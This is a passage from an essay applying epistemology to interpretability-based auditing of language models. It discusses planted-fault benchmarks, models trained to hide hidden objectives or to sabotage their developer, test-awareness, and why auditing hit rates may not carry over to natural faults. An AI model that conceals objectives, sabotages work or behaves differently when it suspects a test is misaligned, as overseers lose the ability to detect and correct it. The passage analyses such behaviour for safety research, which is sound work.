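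Researchers can avoid this circle even when they don't know the right answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, could not observe whether Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, so they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic and predicted that the tool's descriptions would mention testing less often. The rate fell or stayed level in all eleven, though several differences were within the noise. A useless tool could have failed this check, but passing it shows only that the measurement moves in the right direction. On a test involving blackmail, the tool found less awareness of being tested than the model had expressed in writing.

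They could also compare the tool's claims about the input text with the text itself. Many were false, although claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details. As they point out, this comparison doesn't directly test the tool's claims about the model's thinking, which auditors most want. To establish a track record on those claims, researchers need cases where they know the answer by other means. Interpretability researchers can sometimes create the fact they want to detect, whereas the makers of the first thermometers had no trusted thermometer to check theirs against.

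### Planting a fault

This is the purpose of planted-fault tests. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran one of the largest, in roughly these steps:

1. **Plant the behaviour.** They chose 14 behaviours, such as a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B either on conversations that showed the behaviour or on invented documents that described it.
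2. **Train the model to hide it.** They collected prompts that made the models confess, then trained against confession by a weaker and a stronger method. With two ways of planting each behaviour, this gave 56 models.
3. **Check that the fault is there.** All 56 models showed their behaviour more than the original Llama did.
4. **Send in an investigator that doesn't know the answer.** A Claude Haiku 4.5 agent questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and finished with ten guesses.
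5. **Score the guesses.** Another language model judged whether any guess matched the planted behaviour. They ran the investigator 16 times for each model and set of tools, to estimate how often it succeeded.

The result of the check in step 3 depends on the standard used. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) required a model to show its fault on more than half of the relevant prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only 7 of the 13 AuditBench models it screened passed. If a fault is barely present, an investigator's failure to find it is weak evidence about the tool.

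The test also doesn't measure the method's false-alarm rate, because every model tested has a fault and the investigator can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A developer who wants to know whether a new model has any fault needs to know how often the method reports a fault in a model that has none.

### The hidden objective of 2025

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find out what was wrong with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Marks and colleagues had first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They had then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes and avoided telling people to see a doctor.

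Three of the four teams discovered the objective. They had the model's weights and training data, and they used sparse autoencoders, manipulative prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team, which could only query the model, failed. This is a success for auditing, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

Trenton Bricken and colleagues later ran automated agents on the same model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. The successful autoencoder may therefore have helped largely by letting the agents search for incriminating text.

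Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave an agent a natural language autoencoder and no training data, and the agent could identify the root cause. This is better evidence for an internal method. However, they had built the autoencoder for a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from autoencoders built for a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to read.

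### Internal methods against plain questions

An internal method might also get credit for something that an auditor could have learned by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to separate what the method adds from what asking would reveal. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to cite irrelevant facts confidently, and the rest had no training in explanation.

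An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and predicted the model's decisions on 90 further inputs. Let $D$ be the ten examples, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. Zhong and colleagues proved that $W$ can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)},$$

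where $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about $Y$ to someone who already has the other three. If the explanation gives away the whole rule, even a perfect view of the model's internals adds nothing.

The agents' average accuracy, in per cent, was as follows, with a margin of error of about two points:

| What the agent had besides the ten examples | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | Misleading explanations |
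|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the decision. It did well whether or not the model explained itself truthfully, which is what an auditor of a dishonest model needs. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Neither did the *logit lens*, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they would produce if processing stopped there. Its scores depended mostly on which fact it was reading and hardly at all on whether the rule used that fact.

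In AuditBench, the investigator found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs by only chatting with the model. The best tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of raw text and didn't look inside it, raised this to 58.0%. Internal tools helped on the easiest group of models, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with internal tools than with no tool. Steering the models towards honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have.

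The investigator caused some of these failures. Sheshadri and colleagues found cases where a tool found the right evidence but the agent didn't follow it up, and current agents are much more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5. So each hit rate describes how a tool performs when used by a particular investigator on models made in a particular way. This is the generality problem in practice, and it becomes more serious when developers apply the rate to a model whose faults nobody planted.

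### From planted faults to natural ones

The inference that developers want to make runs roughly as follows:

1. The method found a certain share of the planted faults.
2. Natural faults resemble the planted ones in everything that affects the method's chance of finding them.
3. So the method would find a similar share of natural faults.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested an audit based on behaviour. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it. A human auditor, working with an automated one, told all three apart from two harmless versions within two hours. The automated auditor's summary report and average scores had exposed only one of the three. From these results, Treutlein and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's audit would probably catch a current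 Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company.

The audit's record is limited because it covers only overt sabotage and only three saboteurs. Even if the audit caught only 37% of such saboteurs, it would catch all three about one time in twenty. Researchers can fix the small sample by running more trials, but more trials of the same kind would not support the second premise.

For that premise to hold, natural faults must leave similar traces inside the model, but those traces depend on how the fault got there. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models to have quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then examined the models with *activation oracles*, language models that answer questions about another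 model's activations. The oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time when the quirk came from changes to the developer's own post-training data, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise. The quirks were harmless and the models tiny, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models.

The rest of the model must also be alike. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting the rules had damaged Pando's models and made their written reasoning easy to tell from the original model's. They retrained 80 of the models by a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so its poor results in Pando may partly reflect the damage. Planted faults can therefore make a method look better or worse than it is, so a developer can't correct for the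 difference by taking some percentage off the hit rate.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the resemblance more directly, using odd behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When an investigating program renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The researchers collected many such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which edits would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders had all helped in earlier audits of planted faults, but here none of them improved Claude's predictions over reading the transcript alone.

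They suggest as an explanation that a planted secret often shows up as a concept that is active although nothing in the prompt mentions it, so an auditor can look for what doesn't belong, whereas the cause of a natural mistake is usually in the prompt already. The tools tended to report both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The natural language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit changed the behaviour.

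This result doesn't show how well the tools would work on a natural hidden objective. Such an objective might also be active without any mention in the prompt, so it could resemble a planted secret more than a coding mistake does. Internal tools have also pointed to natural faults that researchers later confirmed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and a natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. But according to Karvonen and colleagues, Claude Opus could guess this cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

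Someone who relies on the second premise therefore also relies on a belief about how faults arise in training and what traces they leave. The hit rate isn't evidence for that belief, because it would be the same whether or not natural faults were like the planted ones. Researchers can compare planted faults only with natural faults that someone has already found, and those may be the ones that are easy to find.

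A great deal depends on this belief. Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a hidden fault, and $h$ the method's hit rate on such faults. If the method never accuses clean models, the probability of a fault after a clean audit is

$$\frac{p(1-h)}{1-ph}.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $h = 0.9$, a clean audit lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to about 1%. If the method finds 90% of planted faults but only 20% of natural ones, the probability falls to about 8%.

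### Whether the likeness must be known

Reliabilists can reply that if natural faults do resemble planted ones, the method is reliable on both, so its users have justified beliefs about real models even if they can't prove the resemblance.

Keith Lehrer's story of Mr Truetemp is a well-known objection to this view. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Truetemp's head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. Truetemp doesn't know why he holds these beliefs and has never checked one. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp does not know the temperature, even though his beliefs are reliable. Reliabilists can reject this intuition, and perhaps they should, since children who trust their eyes are in much the same position.

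Unlike Truetemp, developers have evidence about their instruments. Goldman's theory also requires, roughly, that no other reliable process available to the believer would have led them to give up the belief. Reading the research on planted faults is such a process. After the results on quirks and natural mistakes, a developer who assumes that a hit rate carries over unchanged has a defeater to answer, even by reliabilist standards. Answering it requires reasons to think that the current case is like the ones on which the method was tested.

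Reliabilism is also hard to apply to public decisions. Suppose two companies submit identical test results to a regulator, each showing that the company's method detected 90% of planted faults. By luck, natural faults leave the same traces as planted ones in the first company's models but not in the second's. According to reliabilism, the first company's engineers may be justified in trusting their clean audit, and the second company's are not. But the regulator has the same evidence from both, so it can't reasonably approve one model and reject the other.

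Durán's reliability indicators might help, since a regulator can inspect error rates, maintenance records and independent replications. But a regulator who accepts a label because of these indicators has inferred it from beliefs about them. The engineer's belief in the label may still be basic if the indicators made her method reliable and she didn't use them as premises, but the regulator can't act on that.

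The regulator could rely on the engineer's word, as the engineer relies on the probe. A reliabilist would call the resulting belief justified if the engineer is in fact reliable. In practice, however, people can follow the rule "believe reliable engineers" only by believing engineers who seem reliable, so the regulator needs grounds for judging which engineers are reliable. Such grounds would include experiments on how training leaves traces, records of faults in deployed models and the results of other methods, each of which also depends on further beliefs.

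## What coherence is, and what Neurath's raft says about it

A regulator's grounds for believing an engineer always depend on further beliefs. Coherentists don't consider this a defect, because they think every justified belief depends on other beliefs.

### Rebuilding a ship at sea

The best-known image of this view comes from Otto Neurath, a sociologist and philosopher of the Vienna Circle. In "Anti-Spengler" (1921), he compared people to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never start again from the bottom. When they remove a beam, they must replace it at once, and the rest of the ship supports them while they work. They can eventually give the ship an entirely new shape, using old beams and driftwood, but only gradually. Neurath contrasted this with Descartes, who had written of demolishing a building and putting up another from the ground.

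Neurath returned to the ship in "Protocol Sentences" (1932), adding that the sailors have no dry dock. He was arguing against some fellow members of the Vienna Circle, who hoped to rest science on protocol sentences, which report what a named observer perceived at a given time. Rudolf Carnap had described these sentences as needing no verification. Neurath replied that scientists compare every new sentence with the ones they already accept. If it conflicts with them, scientists can reject it or change the system, even if it is a protocol sentence. He imagined a man who writes with both hands at once, recording with one hand that he sees only a table in the room and with the other that he sees only a bird. The two reports conflict, so at least one must be rejected.

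Readings from a model are open to revision in the same way. An engineer writes down that a probe printed 0.93. If the log file, a colleague's notes and a second run all give 0.39, she should conclude that she swapped the digits. A modest foundationalist can agree, since basic beliefs can be overturned. Foundationalists and coherentists disagree about why her note deserved belief before anyone checked it. The foundationalist thinks seeing the screen was enough, while the coherentist thinks the note also needed to fit with her other beliefs, including the belief that people usually copy numbers correctly.

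W. V. Quine made the image famous in *Word and Object* (1960). He had argued in 1951 that beliefs are tested against experience as a group, so when a prediction fails, people can choose which belief to give up. Mechanistic Validity's *Philosophy of Science* applies this to ablation. If removing a component barely changes a model's output, the component may not belong to the circuit, or the researchers may have chosen an unsuitable kind of ablation or prompts that never engage the mechanism. Quine concluded that no belief is immune to revision, including the laws of logic, and that philosophers cannot certify science from outside it.

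Neurath wrote of a ship, but the word "raft" became common through Ernest Sosa's 1980 essay "The Raft and the Pyramid", which contrasted the raft with the foundationalist's pyramid. Paul Lorenzen and Susan Haack had used the word earlier. Lorenzen gave the image a foundationalist meaning when he suggested that people could jump into the water and build a new raft while swimming.

### More than consistency

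The image leaves open what holds the planks together. Coherent beliefs must be consistent, but they must also support one another, so that each is more probable, or easier to explain, given the rest. "Paris is in France", "7 is a prime number" and "GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads" are consistent, since they can all be true at once, but they are not coherent, because none of them gives any reason to believe the others.

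BonJour gave the most detailed account in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). His conditions were roughly these:

1. The beliefs are logically consistent.
2. They are also probabilistically consistent. A person who believes something while believing that it is very unlikely has a less coherent system.
3. The more inferential connections there are between the beliefs, and the stronger these are, the more coherent the system is.
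4. It is less coherent if it splits into groups of beliefs that have little to do with one another.
5. Unexplained anomalies make it less coherent.

Only the first is all or nothing, and BonJour offered no formula for weighing the others.

In 1999 Tomoji Shogenji proposed a measure of one part of this, the extent to which beliefs are more likely to be true together than they would be if they were unrelated:

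$$C(A_1,\dots,A_n) = \frac{P(A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n)}{P(A_1) \times \dots \times P(A_n)}.$$

A value of 1 means two beliefs are irrelevant to each other. Higher values mean they support each other, and lower values mean they conflict. Suppose a model has 100 attention heads. Ten of them show a certain pattern, ten damage the model's copying when researchers ablate them, and eight do both. For a head picked at random, the beliefs "it has the pattern" and "it matters for copying" have a coherence of $0.08/(0.1 \times 0.1) = 8$. If the two properties were unrelated, we would expect only one head to have both, and the value would be 1.

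However, the measure has odd results. If the second belief restates the first, the value rises to $0.1/(0.1 \times 0.1) = 10$, so repeating a finding scores better than confirming it with a different test. Adding an unrelated belief, such as one about the weather, leaves the score unchanged, although unconnected beliefs reduce coherence under BonJour's fourth condition. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the logarithm of a similar ratio, calculated on the assumption that an explanation is correct, to measure how well the explanation ties separate observations together. None of these definitions settles whether a more coherent set of beliefs is also more likely to be true.

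### What happens to the circle

The regress argument ruled out circles because a belief cannot be a premise in its own support. Suppose researchers trust a probe because steering along its direction changes the model's answers. Their evidence that the steering altered what the model treats as true is that the probe's score moved. Each belief rests on the other, so a person who doubted both would have no reason to accept either.

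BonJour answers that the objection assumes justification is linear, passing from one belief to the next. On his view, justification belongs primarily to the whole system of beliefs, and a single belief is justified by being part of that system. So the researchers don't use the probe to prove itself when they ask how well the probe and the steering result fit with everything else they believe, such as what the weights look like and how the model behaves on new prompts. If they have only those two results, their system is very small, with one connection, and a coherentist can call their position weak without calling it circular. In most real disputes, people argue about one claim while taking a large background for granted, and circular reasoning is still a mistake within such an argument.

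The critic must then ask instead why the coherence of a whole system is a reason to think that the beliefs in it are true. A second difficulty is that nobody can survey all their beliefs to check that they cohere. BonJour had to presume that people have a roughly correct grasp of their own beliefs, which is awkward because he had demanded that foundationalists give a reason for everything.

### Induction heads

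Interpretability has one good example of evidence that fits together in this way. If a text has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", an *induction head* makes a language model more likely to follow the next "Mrs" with "Dursley". Another attention head, in an earlier layer, marks each token with information about the token before it. The induction head uses this information to attend to a token whose preceding token matches the current one, then copies that token.

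Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued for a much bigger claim, that such heads might be responsible for most *in-context learning* in large models. By this they meant that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and they measured it by comparing its error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. They studied 34 models and carried out more than 50,000 ablations. Their evidence came from several directions:

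- **Attention patterns.** On repeated sequences of random tokens, some heads attended to the token that had followed the current one last time, and made the model more likely to repeat it.
- **Weights.** In small models made only of attention layers, researchers could work out from the weights how the two heads combine. The mechanism needs at least two layers.
- **Training dynamics.** In models with more than one layer, in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4 while the model trained on its 2.5 billionth to 5 billionth token. Induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.
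- **A changed design.** Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could do the work of two. One-layer models now acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before.
- **Ablation.** When they removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared.

These findings agree, and some also explain others. The weights explain why one-layer models lack induction heads, which in turn explains why those models never show the sudden improvement. The changed design tests this explanation. Someone who distrusts ablation, perhaps because backup heads can hide a component's importance, still has to explain the timing.

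The evidence was much weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and as few as 15 snapshots of each during training, and they rated this evidence as mainly correlational. They also described a rival explanation in which models learn at that moment to combine layers in general, which might allow both induction heads and other mechanisms that contribute to in-context learning.

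Later work strengthened some parts of the account and replaced others. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces the training of a small transformer to 19 quantities. Three of them together form an induction head, and their growth drove the fall in the model's error. When training could change only those three, the head emerged in much the same way, but slightly faster.

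Another test gave the original account less support. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes an experiment on a small model in which researchers replaced the activations that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant and measured how much of the model's performance remained. The simple two-head account explained only 35% of the loss. A more general version explained 89%, because the heads also used information that reached them by other routes. One of the discoverers acknowledged that a software bug had led them to misunderstand the heads in some of their earliest two-layer models.

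The claim about large models has held up least well. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt ablated heads in 12 language models and found that learning a task from a few examples in the prompt depended mainly on a different kind of head, especially in the larger models. Many heads of this kind had started as induction heads earlier in training. Olsson and colleagues measured something slightly different from learning from examples, so this result does not refute their broad hypothesis outright, but it makes the hypothesis harder to believe. Researchers in this case gave up or repaired several beliefs, including one about their own software, while relying on the others, much as Neurath described.

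### A network of lawful relations

Psychologists faced a similar problem because nobody can check a test of anxiety against anxiety itself. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed justifying such a test through a *nomological* ("lawful") *network*. Trochim explains in *The Nomological Network* that the network contains a theory of what the test is supposed to measure, an account of how to measure it, and the links between them. If, according to the theory, anxiety worsens exam results and sedatives reduce it, then people who score high on the test should do worse in exams and score lower after a sedative. If they don't, either the test or the theory is wrong, and the psychologist has to look at the rest of the network to decide which.

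The label "deception feature" is in the same position as "anxiety", and Mechanistic Validity brings the idea to interpretability. The site, last updated in May 2026, offers a framework for judging claims that a component carries out a certain computation in a certain model. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* sets out five grades, each of which requires everything below it:

| Grade | What it adds | Example |
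|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A testable claim with at least one measurement | A probe that predicts whether a noun is plural |
| Causally suggestive | Disrupting the mechanism changes the behaviour more than disrupting random components does | The "Mary and John" circuit as first published |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour, and disrupting it has much less effect on other behaviours | The circuit GPT-2 small uses to pick a later year |
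| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and at least two of three or more predictions have come true | Induction heads |
| Validated (within scope) | The function of every component is known, and a new numerical prediction has come true | A toy transformer that does modular addition |

Two other verdicts are not on the scale. "Disconfirmed" means the evidence counts against the claim, and "underdetermined" means it fits several accounts equally well.

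Only the top two grades depend on a network of predictions, so the scheme is not coherentist throughout. It also limits a claim to the grade that its weakest kind of evidence allows. If the measurements are unreliable, the claim stays at "proposed" however well everything else fits. A pure coherentist might let strong connections elsewhere make up for unreliable measurements. The rule gives measurements a special role, which a modest foundationalist will welcome.

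Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* on induction heads lists six predictions, from the copying pattern in the weights to the sudden change during training. It marks all six as confirmed and gives the grade "triangulated". That grade seems fair for the narrow label "these heads copy what came next last time". But the case study also claims that the mechanism needs exactly two components and leaves little room for alternatives, and the causal scrubbing result counts against both claims. The grade also should not extend to the claim that induction heads explain most in-context learning in large models.

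Most labels are connected to far fewer other findings. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* describes the network around sparse-autoencoder features as thin, and warns that the features may belong to the autoencoder's dictionary rather than to the model. If researchers know a "deception feature" only from the texts that activate it, the feature is connected to almost nothing else.

### A system that has lost touch with the world

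The oldest complaint against coherentism is that a set of beliefs could hang together beautifully and have nothing to do with reality. The *isolation objection* runs roughly as follows:

1. Coherence depends only on how beliefs relate to one another.
2. So a system could stay exactly as coherent while the world around the believer changed completely.
3. Beliefs about the world are justified only if they depend in some way on input from it.
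4. So coherence alone cannot justify beliefs about the world.

Plantinga imagines a climber named Ric resting on a ledge in the Tetons, with coherent beliefs about the valley below him. A burst of radiation then freezes his beliefs. A friend gets him down and takes him to the opera, where he still believes he is sitting on the ledge. His beliefs are as coherent as ever, but they are no longer justified. An auditing team could be in a similar position if its software kept supplying activations stored from an old snapshot of a model. The team's probes, patching results and feature labels might still agree with one another long after the developer had replaced the model.

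BonJour replied with an *observation requirement*. Some beliefs come to people without inference or choice, as when someone looks up and finds herself believing there is a red book on the desk. A system of beliefs can justify beliefs about the world only if it includes the belief that a good variety of these spontaneous beliefs are reliable. They then act as input, since they can clash with what the person already believes and force a change. But they are not basic, because their justification comes from the rest of the system, including the belief that spontaneous beliefs of this kind are usually true.

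Critics answer that this reintroduces foundations. They ask why spontaneous beliefs should have this privilege when beliefs that come to people in dreams do not. If perception gives spontaneous beliefs some justification of their own, they are modest foundations. If their justification comes only from the system, Ric seems to meet the requirement, because his frozen beliefs include the belief that his eyes are reliable. To exclude him, a coherentist has to add that beliefs must actually respond to experience, and experience is not a belief. Some coherentists accept this and include experiences in the system. BonJour himself eventually gave up coherentism and returned to foundationalism.

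The critics seem to be right about pure coherentism, but the requirement is good advice for interpretability on either theory. Evidence about a model should include fresh readings that could have turned out unfavorable, taken from the model that people will actually use.

### Several stories that fit equally well

Input from the world does not remove the other classic objection. In 1934 Moritz Schlick, the leader of the Vienna Circle, complained that if agreement among sentences were all that mattered, a well-made fairy tale would be as good as a history book. The argument is short:

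1. Many systems of belief that contradict one another can be equally coherent.
2. If coherence justified beliefs, all of these systems would be equally justified.
3. At most one of them is entirely true, so coherence gives nobody a reason to choose it over the others.

The observation requirement rules out fairy tales, because nobody's spontaneous beliefs keep confirming them. It helps less when rival accounts fit the same observations, as has happened in interpretability research. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) appeared to give valid explanations of the same model, but proposed mechanisms that were inconsistent with each other.

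Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations one network can have. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by computing "either but not both", or by separately computing "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

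Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly on their own. Each could be read as a system of logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where either might be running. Both algorithms passed a strict intervention test, in a total of 159 places.

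These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. But the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so a network that performs more tasks may have fewer competing explanations. No such count is possible for a language model, but in a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

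### Finding any algorithm in any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general result about *causal abstraction*, a framework for deciding whether a network implements a given algorithm. Suppose a network has to complete a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and the last words are "Kristi gave it to". One algorithm for this uses a single internal variable that records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, researchers first fit an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites the network's activations in new coordinates. One group of these coordinates is supposed to hold the variable. The researchers then copy that group's values from one text to another and check whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm.

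Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, this test can succeed for any algorithm and any network if the map can be as complicated as researchers like. The assumptions include that the network solves the task and that its activations lose no information about the input. A sufficiently flexible map can pick out whatever activations would produce the desired answer, so the map performs the computation that researchers credit to the network.

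In practice they did not even need a network that solved the task. With a complicated map, they matched the ABAB–ABBA algorithm to Pythia language models with 100% accuracy when the models' weights were still random. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but their most complicated map fitted almost perfectly from the start. The fit of a simple linear map followed the model's progress much more closely.

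The obvious remedy, allowing only linear maps, relies on the sometimes false assumption that networks store information along straight directions. Linear maps can also mislead, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed. The paper's thought experiment starts with an ordinary English language model in which a direction $n$ controls whether the next verb is plural. It adds one neuron, with direction $g$, which is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the model's output.

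A map can nevertheless treat the diagonal $u = (g+n)/\sqrt{2}$ as a single variable. If researchers transplant its value from "The woman next to the counter" (activations $h_s$) to "The man next to the counter" ($h_b$), and the two differ only in the new neuron, then $h_s - h_b = 2g$ and the activations become

$$h_b + u\,\bigl(u \cdot (h_s - h_b)\bigr) = h_b + g + n.$$

The transplant has pushed the model one unit towards a plural verb. If that is enough to turn "is" into "are", it looks as though the model uses the subject's gender to choose the verb's number. Similar false features appeared in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks.

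### Choosing between the stories

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) divides the remedies researchers have proposed into two kinds. Researchers can restrict the explanations they consider, for example by preferring simple ones, or they can test the model further, usually with better-targeted interventions. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation of the XOR network. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

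New tests do better. When Sutter and colleagues fitted their complicated map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low, which suggests it had memorised the names. Wilson Wu and colleagues, who pointed out in 2024 that the two groups' explanations clashed, found a more complete account that partly unified them. They turned this account into a compact proof of accuracy for many of the models they trained, but could not get a useful proof from the earlier explanations alone.

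Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers also state each method's assumptions. Activation patching, for instance, assumes that the chosen components cover every causal route and that the patch does not activate a dormant one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even an exact match under intervention does not establish where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented.

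These cases offer coherentists some encouragement. The false stories passed one demanding test, but they fit badly with other things researchers believe. A map that locates a language skill in random weights conflicts with the belief that models acquire such skills in training. The gender story would pass any test that only swapped a man and a woman, but the untouched model still writes "the woman next to the counter is". Researchers need background beliefs to reject these stories, and a larger, better connected set of beliefs rules out more rivals. Foundationalists can use the same beliefs, but they need them too, because the intervention result doesn't settle which story is true.

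More than one explanation may fit all the evidence, and Méloux and colleagues ask whether that matters. All 45,543 explanations of the XOR network agree about what it outputs, so someone who needs only the right answer on those inputs can ignore the differences. But a safety claim also covers situations that nobody has tested, where the explanations may lead to different predictions. Suppose one explanation is that a model refuses dangerous requests because it recognises the danger, and another is that it refuses because it recognises a test. If both fit every transcript and every intervention so far, the evidence does not settle whether the model would refuse a dangerous request outside a test, which is what a developer cares about. The developer then needs an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results, such as giving the model a dangerous request that it has no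 reason to take for a test.

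## When agreement between methods is evidence of truth

Developers seldom have one experiment that settles whether a model is safe. More often they have several imperfect methods, and if these all give the same answer, the agreement looks like a reason to believe it. Some coherentists even argue that agreement can justify a belief when none of the sources deserves any credence by itself. Probability theory can settle much of this dispute.

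### Lewis's witnesses

Much of the modern debate goes back to a passage the philosopher C. I. Lewis published in 1946. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* recounts, Lewis imagined "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Each report may support the story only slightly, and the story may have been improbable to begin with. But Lewis argued that if the witnesses are not telling the truth, their agreement is very surprising, because each could have told any of a huge number of stories.

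In a made-up example, there are 100 suspects, all equally likely to be guilty. Each witness has a 10% chance of knowing who did it and saying so, and otherwise names a suspect at random. If Smith is guilty, a witness names Smith with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. If somebody else is guilty, a witness names Smith only by a random guess, with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.

Let $A$ be the claim that Smith is guilty, and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be two reports of it. Bayes' rule gives the odds on $A$ after both reports:

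$$\frac{P(A\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\neg A\mid E_1,E_2)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}\times\frac{P(E_1\mid A)}{P(E_1\mid\neg A)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid A)}{P(E_2\mid\neg A)}.$$

This version of the rule assumes *conditional independence*, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, knowing one source's result does not help predict the other's. Witnesses who conferred beforehand would violate this assumption.

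Each report here multiplies the odds by 0.109/0.009, or about 12. The probability that Smith is guilty rises from 1% to 11% after one witness, 60% after two and 95% after three. No jury should convict on one such report, but three together make a strong case.

Now suppose the witnesses know nothing and guess. Each names Smith with probability 0.01 whether or not he is guilty, so each report multiplies the odds of his guilt by 1. Agreement among many witnesses would be very unlikely, but equally so whether Smith was guilty or innocent, so the probability of his guilt stays at 1% however many name him.

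### Two clean results

The same arithmetic applies to methods for finding hidden faults in models. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden fault, and that each method misses 20% of faults and never raises a false alarm. After one clean result, the probability of a fault is

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.2}{0.1\times 0.2+0.9\times 1}=\frac{0.02}{0.92}\approx 2.2\%.$$

If a second, conditionally independent method also finds nothing, the 0.2 in this formula becomes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the probability falls to 0.004/0.904, or 0.44%. Each further independent method with the same result divides the odds of a fault by five. If each method instead passed 80% of models, faulty or not, the probability would stay at 10% however many methods agreed.

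Suppose instead that 10% of faults are invisible to every method. If each method still misses 20% of faults overall, it must miss one in nine of the visible ones, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The probability that two methods both miss a fault is then

$$0.1+0.9\times\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^2\approx 0.111,$$

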